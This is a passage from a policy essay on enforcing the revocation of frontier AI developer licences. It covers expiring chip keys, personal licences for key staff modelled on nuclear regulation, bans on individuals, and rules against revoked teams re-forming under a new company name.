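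Enforcing the revocation of one company's licence with governance hardware is easier than enforcing a treaty between rival states. A government could assign a laboratory to break open the chips, whereas a company subject to its own country's courts would have to tamper with tens of thousands of them without any of its technicians reporting it. Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, but need not make it impossible. Seals on chips could meet that standard because chips, unlike model weights, cannot be copied.

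### How long a key should last

A developer's chips keep working after its licence is revoked until their last key expires. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 35% of that. Together they do 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. If the licensing body revokes the licence just after issuing 30-day keys, the chips can still do about 9 × 10^25 operations, close to the 10^26 threshold that US bills use to define a frontier model. A training run that had already used 10^25 operations would just pass the threshold before the keys expired.

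Keys that expire sooner reduce the computing a developer can do after revocation, but they make a fault in the licensing body's own systems more dangerous. The last column of this table assumes that each chip requests a new key halfway through the life of the old one.

| Key lasts | Most work left after revocation | Longest fault before chips start to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.1 × 10^25 operations | 15 days |
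| 7 days | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3½ days |
| 1 day | 3.0 × 10^24 | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 1.3 × 10^23 | 30 minutes |

In December 2018 an expired digital certificate in Ericsson's equipment accidentally cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day. If keys expired after an hour, an attacker who disabled the licensing body's servers could stop every licensed developer's chips within the hour, including those serving hospitals.

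The licensing body could issue 30-day keys to companies in good standing and switch a company to one-day keys as soon as it notified that company of revocation. If the hearing came at least 30 days after the notice, the company's 30-day keys would have expired by then. A company that won its hearing would have lost only some convenience.

According to Ansari, RAND researchers have described chips that fall back to 1% of their performance when a key expires. The 100,000 chips would then need nine years to complete 10^26 operations, so the company could no longer train frontier models. But it could still run a model it already had. If a model with one trillion parameters needs 2 × 10^12 operations for each token, the slowed chips could produce about 175,000 tokens a second. A company whose licence was revoked because its model was dangerous would have to lose the remaining 1% as well.

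The main objection to such keys is that whoever can withhold them can switch off another country's data centres, and many governments would not buy chips on those terms. Several proposals would require a group of governments to approve keys jointly, but Ansari notes that nobody has settled what should happen when one of them does not answer. Any one government could shut down a rival's industry if chips stopped without unanimous approval, or protect its own company from revocation if chips kept running until every government objected. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to be outvoted.

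### The people who know how

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had said it would hire them. The board reinstated Altman and the employees stayed. If they had left, they would have taken most of OpenAI's knowledge of how to train models, in about a week, to a company that already had the chips to use it.

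A developer licence would not have prevented this, because it covers the company. Other industries have rules that apply to individuals. American law requires anyone who operates a nuclear reactor's controls to hold a personal licence from the NRC. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, usually on a simulator, and later have to retrain and pass regular medical checks. The licence is for a particular plant, lasts six years and ends if the operator leaves the company.

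Personal licences like those held by nuclear reactor operators could cover the people who start frontier training runs or give internal agents new permissions, perhaps a few dozen at each developer. These licences would lapse when the company lost its own, and a new employer would have to apply for new ones, so the licensing body would learn who was moving where. The weak point is the examination, because engineers agree on how to run a reactor safely, but nobody could yet write an uncontroversial test on controlling a frontier model.

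The NRC can also ban people who hold no licence. Section 50.5 of its rules forbids employees and contractors from causing a violation through deliberate misconduct, or from giving the agency information they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. The NRC can bar a person who breaks this rule from all work it licenses, often for one to five years.

Proving that someone acted deliberately can be difficult. After workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the NRC banned an engineering manager for five years over what the company had told it about inspections. In 2007 a jury convicted him of making false statements. Yet in 2009 the NRC's own judges set the ban aside because they found that the agency's staff had not proved he knew the statements were false.

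British financial regulation avoids part of this problem by assigning responsibility in advance. Since 2016, banks have needed the regulators' approval to appoint a senior manager, and have had to state in writing what that person is responsible for. If something goes wrong in that area, the regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, without proving deliberate misconduct. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer more than £80,000 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018, which had locked many customers out of their accounts. If a named manager for model security or incident reporting at an AI developer faced the same risk of punishment, that manager would have a reason to put worries in writing and refuse an unsafe deadline.

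### Whether to bar key people

A ban on everyone who had worked for a revoked developer would be unfair. It would punish safety staff who had warned the managers and engineers who had no part in the work that lost the company its licence. It would also give employees more reason to keep quiet, since a report that led to revocation would end their careers. The company would still need some of its staff to guard its weights.

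A general ban on AI work by a revoked developer's staff would not be very useful. The staff know how to train models and can move to countries outside the agreement, and a ban would encourage them to go. The United States set a precedent in chipmaking in October 2022, when the Commerce Department forbade American citizens and permanent residents to support advanced chip production in China without a licence. Some engineers there had to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship. A similar rule could stop a revoked developer's American staff from rebuilding it abroad, but would not bind their Chinese, Indian or French colleagues.

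A narrow ban on frontier work is easier to defend. It would cover people found, after individual hearings, to have falsified reports, hidden copies of weights or ordered others to do so. It should also cover senior managers who ignored clear warnings in their own area. These people are the most likely to repeat the conduct, and fines do little to deter them if they hold shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban could be short because methods change much faster in AI than in reactor engineering, so someone kept away from frontier work for two years would return with much less of an advantage.

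Every party to an international agreement would have to recognise a ban on an individual, or that person could take a job with a licensed developer in another member state. A shared list would make bans easy to check. But a government could list a researcher who had criticised it, so other parties should be able to see the findings behind a ban before they have to apply it.

### The same team under a new name

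A developer licence cannot pass to another company without consent, so a new company formed by the old team would need its own. Under a scheme with size thresholds, the team might escape the main duties for some time. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, applies its main duties to a developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous 36 months. A new company would start with no revenue and no AI spending. It would count as a frontier developer as soon as it began a training run above 10^26 operations, but it could begin that run without a published safety framework or an outside audit.

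The bill counts affiliates, but the old and new companies would be affiliates only if the same people controlled them. If staff left to work for a new investor, their new company would not be an affiliate. The definition also mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it leaves out a subsidiary that a company owns directly. But if the team took its old model along, the bill would probably cover the new company from the start, because it adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning.

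American transport regulators have dealt for years with companies that are ordered to close and carry on under another name, which they call chameleon carriers. In June 2008 federal officials ordered the bus operator Angel Tours off the road. Its owner carried on as Iguala BusMex without waiting for a new permit, and that August one of its buses crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. Since 2012 regulators have been able to treat a re-formed carrier as the old one and merge the two safety records. To identify one, they look for the same owners, managers, addresses, vehicles and staff.

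A licensing body could apply a similar test to AI developers. If a new company had the revoked developer's weights, code, controlling owners or most of its senior technical staff, the old company's record would count in the new application. The new company would have to explain what had gone wrong and what it would do differently. If the old developer had lost its licence because its chief executive lied to inspectors, a team without that person might satisfy the body quickly, but new management would not be enough if the team's own training methods had produced a model that nobody could control.

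Revocation is harder to enforce when the team joins an existing company, as OpenAI's staff nearly did with Microsoft in 2023. Under a licensing system, Microsoft would already have held a licence, so it could have taken on the staff and their working habits without a new one. A licence's condition on organisational change can deal with this by requiring the holder to tell the licensing body before hiring a large group from a revoked developer, explain who would supervise them, and wait for approval before letting them start a frontier training run.
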